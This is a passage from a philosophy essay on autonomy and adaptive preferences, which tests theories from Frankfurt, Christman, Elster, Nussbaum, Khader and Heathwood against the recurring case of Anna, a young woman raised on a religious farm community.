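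Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked where second-order volitions get their authority, since they are desires too. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the wish to refrain to win. Frankfurt treats the third want as the addict's own position, but the addict might not care about it any more than he cares about the other two. He could be a wanton about his second-order desires and wait to see which of them prevails. Watson writes that adding second-order desires to the conflict only increases "the number of contenders", and the same would be true of third-order desires.

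Suppose Anna wishes she didn't feel guilty about leaving. She may have picked up that wish from a cousin who sneers at the community, and she may be no more attached to it than to the guilt. We can't tell which of the two she would defend just from knowing that one is about the other.

Frankfurt had seen that the series of higher-order desires might go on forever. He answered that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no question about them. Watson found this unhelpful. If being decisive just means refusing to ask again, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment itself makes the desire hers, the orders of desire don't help explain why it is hers. People also usually commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires. Anna is likely to ask whether she should stay, long before she asks which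 of her desires she would like to be moved by.

Watson preferred to distinguish desiring a thing from valuing it. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket, though neither sees any good in it. A person's values are roughly the ends and principles that she would give, when calm and honest with herself, as her idea of a good life. In an example close to Anna's case, a person may be reluctant to move away from her family, and feel qualms at the thought, only because of how she grew up, without judging that she ought to stay. On this account her reluctance isn't a value, even though she expresses it in moral words and feels guilty if she goes against it.

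This view handles Anna's guilt better than counting orders of desire does. We would ask her, when she is calm, whether she thinks she owes it to her family to stay. If she doesn't, the guilt isn't one of her values, however sick it makes her feel. But the elders may have taught her to believe she owes it to her family, as well as to feel guilty. Watson recognized that a person can reject some of her values only by relying on others she keeps, and Anna may have learned all of hers from the same few people.

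Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compared reflection to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking for ever, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop once she is confident that she would keep getting the same answer. Similarly, a person can commit herself *wholeheartedly* to a desire when she has no reservations about it and believes that more thought would not change her mind. Frankfurt later added that she need only be *satisfied* with her desires, meaning that she has no interest in changing them. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, by this stage he understood identification as acceptance rather than approval, so someone can identify with a desire she considers trivial. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters doubts how far these successive answers succeed.

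Satisfaction does stop the regress, because having no wish to change is not a further desire. The comparison with arithmetic is less helpful. A sum has a right answer whether or not anyone is confident of it, and a child who has learned the multiplication table wrongly will get the same wrong answer each time she checks. If Anna is confident that more thought would not change her mind, she is making a prediction, which may be a poor one if nobody has ever given her a good argument for leaving. The view then needs some of the information it was supposed to do without.

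Wholeheartedness also comes more easily to sheltered people. Ruth, who gave up twenty years of accountancy for the farm, may still miss her colleagues and her flat. It would be odd to conclude that knowing what she gave up makes the farm less her own choice than it is Anna's. Frankfurt can reply that Ruth may miss them and still have no reservations about staying. But if she were torn between staying and leaving, he would have to doubt that either preference was fully hers, when many of us would say that both were.

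### Ann, Beth and the dean

So far the theory depends only on how a person's current attitudes fit together. A story in Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) suggests that this is a mistake. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth, an equally gifted colleague, cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has worked out over years of careful thought. Their dean, who wants more publications, has psychologists find out what makes Ann so industrious. He then has brainwashers secretly give Beth the same values and remove those that compete with them.

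Beth wakes up wanting to work. She is surprised, but when she examines her new priorities, she finds they support one another and she wholeheartedly approves of them. If approval is enough, her devotion to philosophy is now as much her own as Ann's is, since the two women match in every respect that the theory considers. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous here and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life, which she had used for years to form the values they removed.

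Frankfurt can handle the earlier kind of manipulation much more easily. According to other lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his account implies that someone who acts on a desire planted by a hypnotist lacks free will. She would presumably disown such a desire if she noticed it. Beth cannot disown hers, because the manipulation has also changed what she finds important. In the version in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr, 2019), Beth is a student whose professor arranges the brainwashing. She has planned a camping trip, finds that she would now rather study, weighs the reasons on each side and stays at her desk. She deliberates perfectly well, but on the basis of the changed values. Psychologists have produced much smaller effects of this sort in experiments on choice blindness, in which people explain and defend choices that they never made.

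Frankfurt accepted the consequence, writing in 1971 that if someone had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both could be fully responsible when the addict took the drug. He later said much the same of people whose manipulators had given them an entirely new character, arguing that circumstances outside our control shape all of us anyway. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* likewise argues that how someone acquired her values makes little difference to whether we may blame her for acting on them.

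Frankfurt's reply may be right about blame. If Beth now forgets her friends' birthdays, perhaps they can fairly resent it. But a person can be answerable for acting on a preference even if we doubt that it is hers in the sense that matters here, so the reply leaves a good part of Mele's example unanswered.

The example shows less about Anna than it may seem to. Beth already had values of her own, and the dean destroyed them. Anna's mother did not destroy any such values when she taught Anna to sing. Ruth would be a closer parallel to Beth if the elders had drugged her at forty-five and given her a taste for hymns.

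### Conditions on how a preference arose

Gerald Dworkin tried to exclude cases like Beth's by adding a second condition to approval. Vice's thesis *Personal Autonomy* (1999) describes both conditions. The first, *authenticity*, requires a person to identify with her desires and values after critical reflection. The second, *procedural independence*, requires that nothing has influenced her reflection so as to make it "in some way alien to the individual". Hypnosis and subliminal suggestion are standard examples of such influences. Beth fails the second condition because her approval depends on values that the brainwashers gave her.

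The meaning of "alien" is less clear. If every outside influence makes reflection alien, nobody has ever been autonomous. If only influences the person would reject make it alien, the second condition adds little to the first. Dworkin saw that he needed to separate influences that undermine a person's powers of reflection from those that improve them. Any such list will be open to dispute, and Vice argues that some people could meet both conditions without being autonomous, but the two kinds of influence still have to be separated. In *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, Christman makes the related point that we could not fully describe self-direction without listing the influences that have to be absent.

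Anna's childhood had both kinds of influence. Her father showed her how to tell when barley is ripe, and she could check what he told her against the crop. When she was five, an elder told her that girls who take the train go to hell, and sent her to bed when she asked how he knew. Both lessons shaped what she wants, and she agreed to neither. But her father's lesson left her better able to judge things for herself, while the elder's was meant to stop her from doing so.

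Hardly any preferences formed in childhood would count as a person's own if she had to have chosen her influences or weighed them at the time. The city accountant's parents praised him for good marks and told him that people who work with their hands have failed at school. By ten he wanted to work in an office. He had no more consented to this influence than Anna had to the hymns, and nobody had shown him life on the farms to test his ambition. If Anna's preferences are alien to her because she acquired them so early, his are alien to him for the same reason.

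Mele's approach suggests one way out. A small child has not yet developed the ability to control her mental life, so her parents can't bypass it as the dean bypassed Beth's. Ordinary childhoods therefore pass the test, but so does anything an elder teaches early enough. It seems better to ask what an upbringing leaves a person able to do, such as whether Anna can follow an argument against her faith to the end or admit a doubt to a friend without panic. By this standard, most childhoods pass in some respects and fail in others. For example, Anna may have excellent judgment about farming even though her judgment about leaving is hardly her own.

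John Christman also looks at history, but lets Anna judge it herself. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) describes how Christman built on Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories by adding an account of how people come to their beliefs and desires. Christman first asked whether a person would have resisted the development of a desire if she had attended to it at the time. In his later version, she reflects on the desire now, repeatedly and in varied circumstances, knowing how it arose and with nothing distorting her reflection. If this would leave her *alienated* from the desire, so that she felt it had no acceptable place in the story of her life, she is not autonomous with respect to it.

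Anna need not admire the desire. She may think her stubbornness is a fault, and trace it to her grandfather, and still recognize herself in it. According to a review of Christman's book *The Politics of Persons*, he holds that a person can be autonomous even if she is psychologically unable to revise her deepest commitments and never had a variety of lives open to her. He thinks it unrealistic to demand that people be able to reject the commitments that define them. So Anna doesn't fail the test merely because she has no money for the train and couldn't imagine boarding it.

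Suppose she finds an old notebook in which the elders planned their lessons. On one page they wrote that if the children are frightened of the train, they will stay when they grow up. She might be furious, and from then on regard her guilt as something the elders did to her. She might also go on singing the hymns, although the same people taught them to her. Christman's test would then distinguish her guilt from her wish to sing, without ruling out everything she learned as a child or relying on the visitor's opinion of cities. The test requires only a small part of full information, which is how she came to want what she wants.

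But she might read the notebook and conclude that the elders were wise. She would then be judging their lessons by the values those lessons gave her. Beth's case is a bigger problem. If someone told her what the dean had done, she could reply that she used to waste her weekends and is grateful to him. She reasons as well as Ann does. Christman excludes distorted reflection, but the brainwashers changed only what Beth cares about, not her powers of reflection. To exclude her, he would have to count that change as a distortion in itself. He would then need to explain which changes of values distort reflection, and Dworkin left a very similar question open.

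Christman himself raises another difficulty in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, where he worries that a theory like his seems to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Few of us could say why we like the music we like. Outsiders are in a still worse position, and *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?* proposes that they call a desire inauthentic only if they have sufficient reason to believe that the person would disapprove of it after informed and critical reflection. Quante also thinks we should presume that people are autonomous and then consider specific challenges.

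This is probably the most sensible way to treat ordinary childhoods. Nobody has to trace where all her tastes came from before they count as hers. The notebook gives us a specific reason to doubt that Anna's fear of the train is her own, and nothing comparable counts against her love of singing. But the presumption favours elders who keep no notebooks, so we can use it to decide how to treat Anna but not to establish for certain which of her preferences are her own.

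### Whose true self?

All these theories assume some connection between what a person endorses and who she really is. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have tested whether most people make the same connection. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which some participants read about a man who feels a strong distaste for gay people but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who strongly desires men but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. Liberal participants tended to assign the reflective belief to the man's true self only when it was favourable to gay people, and conservatives only when it was unfavourable. If they had followed Frankfurt, both groups would have assigned it to his true self in both stories.

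Newman and colleagues then gave 54 undergraduates one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other he believes in favouring his own race, and feels a pull towards equality. Each time Jim wishes that the pull would stop. Participants rated four statements about it on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), so lower numbers mean more agreement:

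| Statement | When the pull is towards equality | When the pull is towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him to it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him to it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

Participants understood the stories, since they rated Jim's feelings and beliefs nearly the same in both. But they were much more willing to say that he valued equality, against his own considered opinion, than that he valued discrimination. A statistical analysis suggested that their views about his true self explained the difference. The sample was small, and the students agreed only slightly that Jim valued equality, with a rating of 4.41.

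The same researchers found a similar pattern with other questions. In one experiment, 139 adults read about a professional criminal who breaks a resolution. They agreed more strongly that he showed weakness of will when he had resolved to give up crime and then took the money (5.73 on a nine-point scale) than when he had resolved to carry on and his conscience stopped him (2.74).

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the earlier experiments with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, for example by starting or giving up heavy drinking. On average, they attributed 2.72 out of four good changes to the person's true self, compared with 2.14 out of four bad ones. Six of the eight moral scenarios fitted this pattern. Of the other two, one about a romantic partner showed no clear difference. In the other, about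 a boss, 233 people attributed the bad change to the true self and 180 attributed the good one to it, in groups of about 400.

Participants rated on a nine-point scale to what extent each change came from the person's true self. Liberals gave 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction, while conservatives gave 5.57 to liberal changes and 6.63 to conservative ones. This is strong evidence that people's own values influence what they see in others. But Lee and Feldman did not repeat the experiment on the man whose beliefs conflict with his desires, so the evidence that moral views outweigh *endorsement* comes from fewer and smaller studies.

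Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses such findings against the philosophers' favourite example. Sandra craves heroin and wishes that she didn't, and most of us feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Now suppose instead that heroin disgusts her, but all her friends take it and she wishes she could get over her disgust. She rejects the disgust as firmly as she rejected the craving in the first case, yet few of us would say that it is not part of her true self. Knobe concludes that the original example persuades us because heroin is bad, not because Sandra rejects her craving.

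To remove this influence, he describes a student who can't stop reading about one subject although she always concludes that she should concentrate on another. According to Knobe, most people think her urge to read about the first subject reflects her true self, but he gives no figures for this case. If he is right, people give reflection less weight than desire when morality isn't involved, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Frankfurt's theory.

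Other research has similar findings but doesn't settle what explains them. In *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, participants judged a drug user to be further from his true self when the drug made him morally worse than when it made him better, even if the drug itself was a bad one. The paper acknowledges that other theories might explain its results. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* discusses a study by the psychologist Nina Strohminger of families caring for people with dementia. The families felt the loss of the person's true self more acutely when the disease affected moral judgment than when it mainly affected memory.

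None of this directly refutes the endorsement view. Frankfurt wanted to know what makes a desire a person's own, and most people could be wrong about that, just as they could be wrong about what makes a proof valid. Liberals and conservatives disagree about the same man's true self, and they can't both be right, which is a reason for caution. Korsgaard's argument depends even less on how people react to stories about addicts, because it starts from what it takes to act for a reason.

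The experiments do more to weaken the evidence for Frankfurt's view. Much of its appeal comes from the example of the unwilling addict, and if we side with him mainly because we disapprove of his drug, the example gives us little reason to believe that endorsement makes a desire one's own. A better example would involve a desire we had no moral opinion about, and in that case our reactions may favour the desire over the person's reflection on it. Someone who still accepts the view needs an argument for it, such as that a person can answer for what she endorses in a way that she can't answer for a craving.

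They are also a warning to anyone who claims to know what Anna wants deep down. A visitor who thinks a free life is better than an obedient one will tend to conclude that Anna longs for the city despite seeming content, while an elder will tend to conclude that even a neighbour who left years ago still belongs at home. Anna's upbringing may shape her account of herself too much, but their accounts of her may be shaped just as much by what they would like her to be.

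## The view that a contented life can still be a bad one

Anna could approve of every desire that keeps her on the farm and still be badly off. Suppose the well makes her family ill twice a year, her schooling went no further than the prayer book, and the fields she works will go to her brothers. She has never known anything different and doesn't mind. An endorsement theorist can say that her contentment is her own. Jon Elster, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum would hardly be reassured by that, because people who can't have something often stop wanting it.

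### Elster and the grapes

In *Sour grapes* (1982), Elster uses the fable of the fox and the grapes against utilitarians, who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Once the fox has decided that the grapes are sour, he no longer wants them, so a utilitarian sees no loss in keeping them from him. Elster replies that we can hardly justify excluding the fox by pointing to a preference that his exclusion caused.

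Elster objects to only some adjustments of this kind. A man who misses a promotion might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking about the facts. He might decide that the top job wasn't worth having anyway, which is sour grapes. Or he might see why he is miserable and set about enjoying the free time that his lesser job leaves him. Elster calls this last response *character planning*. The man acts on a desire about his own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend, whereas sour grapes happen "behind my back". Elster thinks character planning can make people happier without making them less autonomous.

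Sour grapes usually lead a person to belittle what he can't have, and can leave him wanting even less than he could get. Character planning tends instead to make him fonder of what he has. A man in an imperfect marriage, for example, can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he can learn to appreciate his wife's good points. If Anna can't praise the farm without adding that city people are all wretched, that is some sign of sour grapes. But Elster thinks we can usually tell the two apart only by finding out how the want arose.

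Elster admits that he can't define an autonomous want, but he offers some rough tests for adaptation. If Anna wants to stay and knows that she is free to leave, necessity can't be what makes her want to stay, though other unhealthy influences might. If she isn't free to leave, wanting other things she can't have, such as a piano or a share of the land, is some evidence that she hasn't adapted, since someone who adjusted her wants to fit her circumstances would probably have given those up too. Losing an option also shouldn't reverse a person's other preferences. A fox who gives up on grapes should not start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. Elster also gives the example of a man who, while free, would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside would rather be a guard than a free man. Having few options makes adaptation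 more likely but doesn't prove it, because Anna might have chosen the farm from a hundred possible lives.

Elster also separates adaptation from learning, a distinction that applies to the visitor's tour. If Anna comes to prefer the city while she lives there, but prefers the farm again soon after going home, she had only got used to living in the city. If she still prefers the city after going home, she has more likely learned something, although addictions can be hard to reverse too. Elster considers a policy of letting people try out other lives before they commit to one. He thinks people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would make a better informed choice, but would have "less substance as persons".

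La Fontaine ends his version of the fable by asking whether it wasn't better for the fox to dismiss the grapes than to complain. Elster quotes this version at the head of the title chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, and his example of the Industrial Revolution suggests an answer. In a version with invented numbers, villagers get 10 units of satisfaction from their old way of life. Factories arrive and incomes rise, but wants rise faster, so the villagers now get only 7. They would get 4 if they went back, because they would miss what they have, and 9 if they were richer still. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to prefer the old village. A utilitarian who only consults preferences has no answer, because the villagers preferred the old life before the change and prefer the new one after it.

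Elster thinks it can be right to prefer the factories, even though he concedes that the villagers were happier before. They no longer have adaptive preferences, and he thinks a small loss of welfare need not outweigh a large gain in autonomy. His argument gives us a reason to think that contentment isn't all that matters, but it doesn't settle whether the old life was bad for the people who lived it.

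### Women who accepted too little

Sen and Nussbaum pay more attention to what people go without. In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, an Indian public health institute surveyed an area near Calcutta. Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that using satisfaction as the measure means approving of people's quiet acceptance of a bad fate.

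The survey is better evidence of what the widows said than of what they wanted. They may have felt as ill as the men but thought it improper to tell a stranger. Whether or not they did, an official who planned clinics based on people's answers would have sent the doctors to the widowers.

Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Another woman, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work. She never protested, because she thought this was how things were and would remain.

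Nussbaum thinks Elster's account condemns too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave up the idea, as most such children do. She stopped wanting something she couldn't get, and there was nothing wrong with that. On her view, the women in Andhra Pradesh are different because people have a right to health and nourishment but not to a career in opera. We can't draw this distinction by looking only at how a want arose.

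She makes a similar point about information. Poor women in Gujarat watch videos of women like themselves doing skilled work, and gain the confidence to try it. If the videos had taught them to hide at home all day, nobody would say that watching had corrected their preferences. We approve of the actual videos because we already think that self-respect and economic independence are good. Likewise, the visitor would probably not call his tour a success if it taught Anna to despise her own mind.

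Nussbaum therefore starts from a list of *central capabilities*, things that every person should be able to do or be, such as living in good health, taking part in politics and holding property on equal terms with men. In her view, when we choose basic political principles, we should count people's wish to keep a capability they have grown used to having, but not their acceptance of lacking one they have grown used to doing without.

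Nussbaum wants people to be *able* to do these things, but leaves it to them whether they do. If Anna had clean water, a proper education, equal rights to the land and a real chance to leave, she could still spend her life on the farm reading nothing but the prayer book. The list is also a set of demands on governments rather than a complete account of a good life. So Nussbaum can say that Anna's society has wronged her without saying that her love of the farm is a mistake.

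Preferences still play a supporting part. Women who learn to read, or to stand up to violent husbands, don't want to go back, and Nussbaum takes this as evidence that they have learned something. The argument resembles Mill's appeal to competent judges and faces a similar objection, because some women do return to the veil or to a traditional household. Nussbaum replies that these women have changed how they live without asking the state to take the choice away from everyone. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil but vehemently opposed making it compulsory. This is a good defence of political freedom. But if a woman's return to a simple life never counts as evidence against the list, we should be cautious about treating other women's refusal to return as evidence for it.

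One item on Nussbaum's list, the ability to live in relation to animals and nature, matters especially to farmers. She added it because Scandinavian participants in her project insisted on it, though some South Asian participants thought it a romantic luxury. She accepts that people used to nature can adapt to life with little of it, and that people used to little of it can adapt to more, as Elster would expect. So her evidence from changes people don't want to undo can't show whether Anna is better off in her fields than in a city flat.

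### Khader's version of the test

Serene Khader agrees that some preferences are bad for the people who have them, but she objects to treating those people as incompetent choosers. According to Ann Cudd's review of Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader calls a preference adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with *basic flourishing*, a deliberately vague idea of a minimally good human life.
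2. The person formed it in conditions that do not favour such flourishing.
3. We believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

The fox no longer qualifies, since he can flourish without grapes. Anna's preference for the farm wouldn't qualify either if she had clean water and a decent education, but her willingness to drink from the bad well probably would.

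Khader lists mistakes that outsiders make when they apply such ideas. They assume a person prefers something when she is only making the best of a bad situation. Jayamma, for example, put up with low wages, but nobody had offered her higher ones. Outsiders also overlook trade-offs that other people have forced on someone, as when a woman risks HIV because she could lose her income and safety by refusing her husband. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. The visitor is at risk of making all these mistakes, particularly the last, since much of what puzzles him about Anna is that she doesn't live as he does.

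The third condition in Khader's definition brings back a modified form of the full-information test. Anna has to experience better conditions, so she may need a new well and a school as well as facts about them. Khader also wants outsiders to work out with Anna what flourishing would involve, instead of predicting it themselves. They apply the test only to preferences that already look harmful, so Anna doesn't have to justify her liking for hymns by comparing them with other songs.

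It is still a prediction, though, and it can separate the question of whether a preference is adaptive from the question of whether it harms the person. Khader might want to keep those questions together. Suppose Anna gets her new well and decides after a year that she prefers the old one, because her grandfather dug it. If we could have foreseen this, her preference wouldn't have counted as adaptive, although the water would make her just as ill. Khader admits that people who really don't want to flourish are hard cases for her theory.

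Cudd also asks why we should call a woman's preference adaptive if she chooses sensibly among terrible options, since the fault lies in the options. She thinks Khader moves too quickly from the claim that outsiders shouldn't tell people to abandon their cultures to the claim that those people's preferences must be autonomous. Anna's upbringing may have damaged her judgment even if it would be rude and useless to tell her so.

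### In defence of adapting

Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of them separates the good ones from the bad. Suppose Anna's uncle wanted to join the navy, failed the eye test and took up beekeeping instead. He knows he would never have kept bees if the navy had taken him. He sometimes thinks about this and is glad he has them. It would be perverse to tell him that he doesn't really want to keep bees, or that beekeeping does him no good, just because he took it up after a disappointment.

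Bruckner's view works well for the uncle, who remembers wanting something else, but less well for people who learned their standards in the same place as their preferences. Before the programme arrived, the women in Andhra Pradesh might well have approved of their lives if asked. Bruckner could require more reflection, or better informed reflection, but then he would need to say how much, and the approval people give as they are would no longer settle the question.

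Dale Dorsey argues that adaptation is a red herring. When an adaptive preference troubles us, he thinks, a more familiar problem will explain why better than adaptation does. If Anna dislikes the city because she believes lies about it, the problem is her ignorance. If the well is making her ill, the problem is the water, and if her brothers take the land, the problem is injustice. None of these problems depends on her having adapted. Nussbaum's theory gives Dorsey some support, since it accepts a habituated preference for literacy but rejects an equally habituated preference against it.

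I think Dorsey is right that adaptation doesn't make a preference bad, but it can make the preference weaker evidence of how good a life is. If Anna would have been content with almost any life she was born into, we can't learn much from her contentment about how good this one is, so we have to look at the conditions she lives in, such as the well.

Elizabeth Barnes shows how easily people can abuse that warning. Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they have no wish to become non-disabled. Others often explain these reports away as adaptation, assuming that nobody could be content with such a body without lowering her expectations. Barnes objects that this reasoning takes for granted that disability is bad for people, which is what the speakers deny. The same reasoning would let a prejudiced majority dismiss gay people's reports that they are glad to be gay.

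Her argument allows us to doubt what contented people say, but only if we have a reason beyond disapproving of their lives. A doctor can test Anna's water without assuming anything about the value of farming. The visitor has no comparable test to show that a life of barley and hymns is too small for her, and she knows far more about that life than he does.

### Goods that matter with or without our approval

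Hybrid theories of well-being try to accommodate both views. On the version that Derek Parfit suggested and Shelly Kagan developed, a person benefits only when she enjoys something worth having. She gets no benefit from a great novel that bores her, or from enjoying something worthless.

Steven Wall and David Sobel think this is too strict in both directions. Someone who greatly prefers one whisky to another benefits more from drinking it, although neither taste is objectively better. And a child whose parents make her learn the violin can benefit from the skill even if she never enjoys it. So something can benefit a person either because it is objectively good or because she likes it. Wall and Sobel think only a life as a whole has to be acceptable by both standards. Misery can ruin a life full of knowledge and achievement, and a very pleasant life can still be bad if it is debased or entirely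 pointless.

Anna's life is far from either extreme. Even with the bad well, it contains friendship, skill and serious work, and she enjoys it. On Wall and Sobel's view, she could have a good life that clean water and books would improve. They would count the books as a benefit even if she were slow to like them, although she would benefit more if she came to enjoy them.

Wall and Sobel also leave an important role for preferences when the objective goods don't settle a choice. If the farm and the city are both good, and neither is objectively better, whichever Anna prefers may be better for her. They want such a preference to be accurately informed about its object, so full information still matters, but only in choosing among lives that are worth living anyway. They assume, without argument, that there are objective goods. Someone who rejects that assumption will see no reason to override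 Anna's liking for the farm.

### Two farmers

Leah works the next farm. She knows as little about the city as Anna does, has the same tasks and friends, and is just as content. But an aunt in the city has kept a room for Leah since she was eighteen and has sent her papers and the fare. Leah has always known she could go. Anna has no money, no papers and nobody to stay with. Some communities give all their young people a choice like this, as the Amish do before baptism, but Anna's never did.

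Elster would count Leah as freer than Anna, because necessity can't explain Leah's wish to stay but might explain Anna's. He would need to know more about Anna before concluding that it did, and a few wants that she can't satisfy would suggest that it didn't. Nussbaum would object to Anna's situation however Anna's wants arose, because Anna has no real opportunity to choose another life. The fact that Anna doesn't mind doesn't excuse the people who should have given her that opportunity.

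For Khader, Anna's lack of a fare matters less than what life on the two farms is like. If both women have what they need for basic flourishing, neither preference is adaptive, even though Anna never had an alternative. If both drink from the bad well, Khader's verdicts on them could differ. Anna's acceptance of the water easily fits the definition of an adaptive preference, but Leah could have left at any time, so it is less clear that she formed the same preference in bad conditions. Yet it would be odd to worry less about Leah's health for that reason.

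Bruckner would treat Leah and Anna alike if each approves of her preference on reflection, and Dorsey would treat them differently only if he found some other fault. On Wall and Sobel's theory, their lives are also equally good, unless having options is itself one of the objective goods. I find it plausible that their days on the farm are equally good. Leah does have something valuable that Anna lacks, a kind of security that would matter if either woman married a violent man or lost her faith.

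Suppose Leah's aunt offers Anna a room and the fare too, and Anna declines. Nussbaum can say that Anna has gained an opportunity she was entitled to, even though she doesn't use it. Anna's preference would now pass Elster's test, since she wants to stay and knows that she is free to go. It seems to pass too easily, because an offer made when she was thirty can't change how she came to want the farm in the years when she had no way out.

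## The view that no ideal self outranks the actual one

When Anna turns down a room in the city, the visitor may wonder what a better informed Anna would have said. Sceptics about idealization don't think that Anna's answer would settle the matter. Some hold that people's actual wants determine what is good for them, once we set aside mistakes about means. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees the appeal of consulting a wiser self, but he argues that a person could become many different wiser selves, and that none of them has authority over her unless she chooses to give it.

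### Wants as they stand

In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) defends the plainest version of the idea, that a person's life goes well if she gets what she actually desires. He considers two reasons for asking instead what she would desire with full information. She may want something only because of a false belief, or fail to want something only because she doesn't know the truth about it. Murphy thinks neither reason justifies the change. According to Heathwood, he also denies that there are any instrumental desires. If he is right, Williams's gin drinker never desired to drink what was in the bottle. He desired gin and falsely believed the bottle contained it, so we can explain why the petrol would do him no good without correcting his desires.

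Heathwood's (2005) defence of actual desires in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, which dealt with the man allergic to cherries, rests on a sum. It adds up the intensity of every intrinsic desire satisfied in a person's life and subtracts the intensity of every one frustrated. For example, a thirsty man is beside a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Using invented numbers, suppose his thirst has an intensity of 8, and getting sick from the water would frustrate other desires with a total intensity of 30. If he drinks, he scores 8 − 30 = −22. If he doesn't, he scores −8. So it is better for him not to drink, and we can explain this without asking what he would want if he knew about the pollution.

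Drinking the water may still be good for him in one way. Heathwood asks us to imagine that both lives end a few minutes after the choice, before any sickness begins. The man who drank seems slightly better off than the man who died thirsty, which suggests that the desire itself was not the problem.

Heathwood adds that a desire counts as satisfied only if the person still has it when she gets what she wanted. This explains why things that disappoint us once we have them don't benefit us, a problem Sidgwick had handled with his perfect forecast. It also applies to many of the desires that advertisers create. Someone who orders a hair-cutting vacuum cleaner advertised on late-night television will probably not want it by the time it arrives. If he still wants it, and goes on liking it, Heathwood accepts that it benefits him. Heathwood doesn't think a desire is defective just because we object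 to how it arose. By this standard, singing hymns is good for Anna if she loves it, whatever the elders intended when they taught her.

The theory protects Anna's preference for the farm less than one might expect, because it compares whole lives, including desires she would acquire along the way. Suppose her life on the farm would score 60 and her life in the city 75, because in the city she would come to love the cello and have one to play. The city would then be better for her, even if she would prefer the farm for as long as she stayed there. Heathwood can therefore explain how she might miss out on the cello even though going without it frustrates none of her desires, since a life with it might satisfy more desires.

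The same sum seems to allow us to benefit people by giving them desires that are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit imagined offering someone an addictive drug that brings neither pleasure nor pain. She would wake each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which Parfit would always supply. Her score would go up every day, but hardly anyone would accept the offer.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, responds by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In one sense, a person desires whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the other, she desires only what attracts her. Warren Quinn's example of a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees shows that someone can have the first kind of desire without the second. Heathwood gives the more familiar example of a smoker who spends a month resisting his cravings. Each day he does what he most wants, which is not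 to smoke, yet the month is miserable. Heathwood counts only desires of the second kind as relevant to well-being.

This gives us another way to separate Anna's love of the work from her guilt about leaving, without needing an informed Anna or the elders' notebook. Staying benefits her if it appeals to her. If she stays only because the thought of the train makes her feel sick, she does what she is disposed to do but benefits little or not at all. An upbringing can produce real enthusiasm as well as dread, though, and Heathwood would count the enthusiasm in full. His theory is about what is good for Anna, so it leaves open whether her enthusiasm is authentic.

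### The economists' inner agent

Economists ran into the same dispute when experiments showed that people's choices were less consistent than economic models assumed. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. The median value was $3.12 among students choosing between a mug and money, and $7.12 among those who already had a mug and could sell it back. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't tell us which price is mistaken.

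Many behavioural economists respond with *preference purification*. They treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use this idea to defend "nudges", such as arranging a cafeteria so that customers pick healthier food. They say that nudges make people better off by their own judgment, but the judgment they have in mind is that of someone very much like the informed self.

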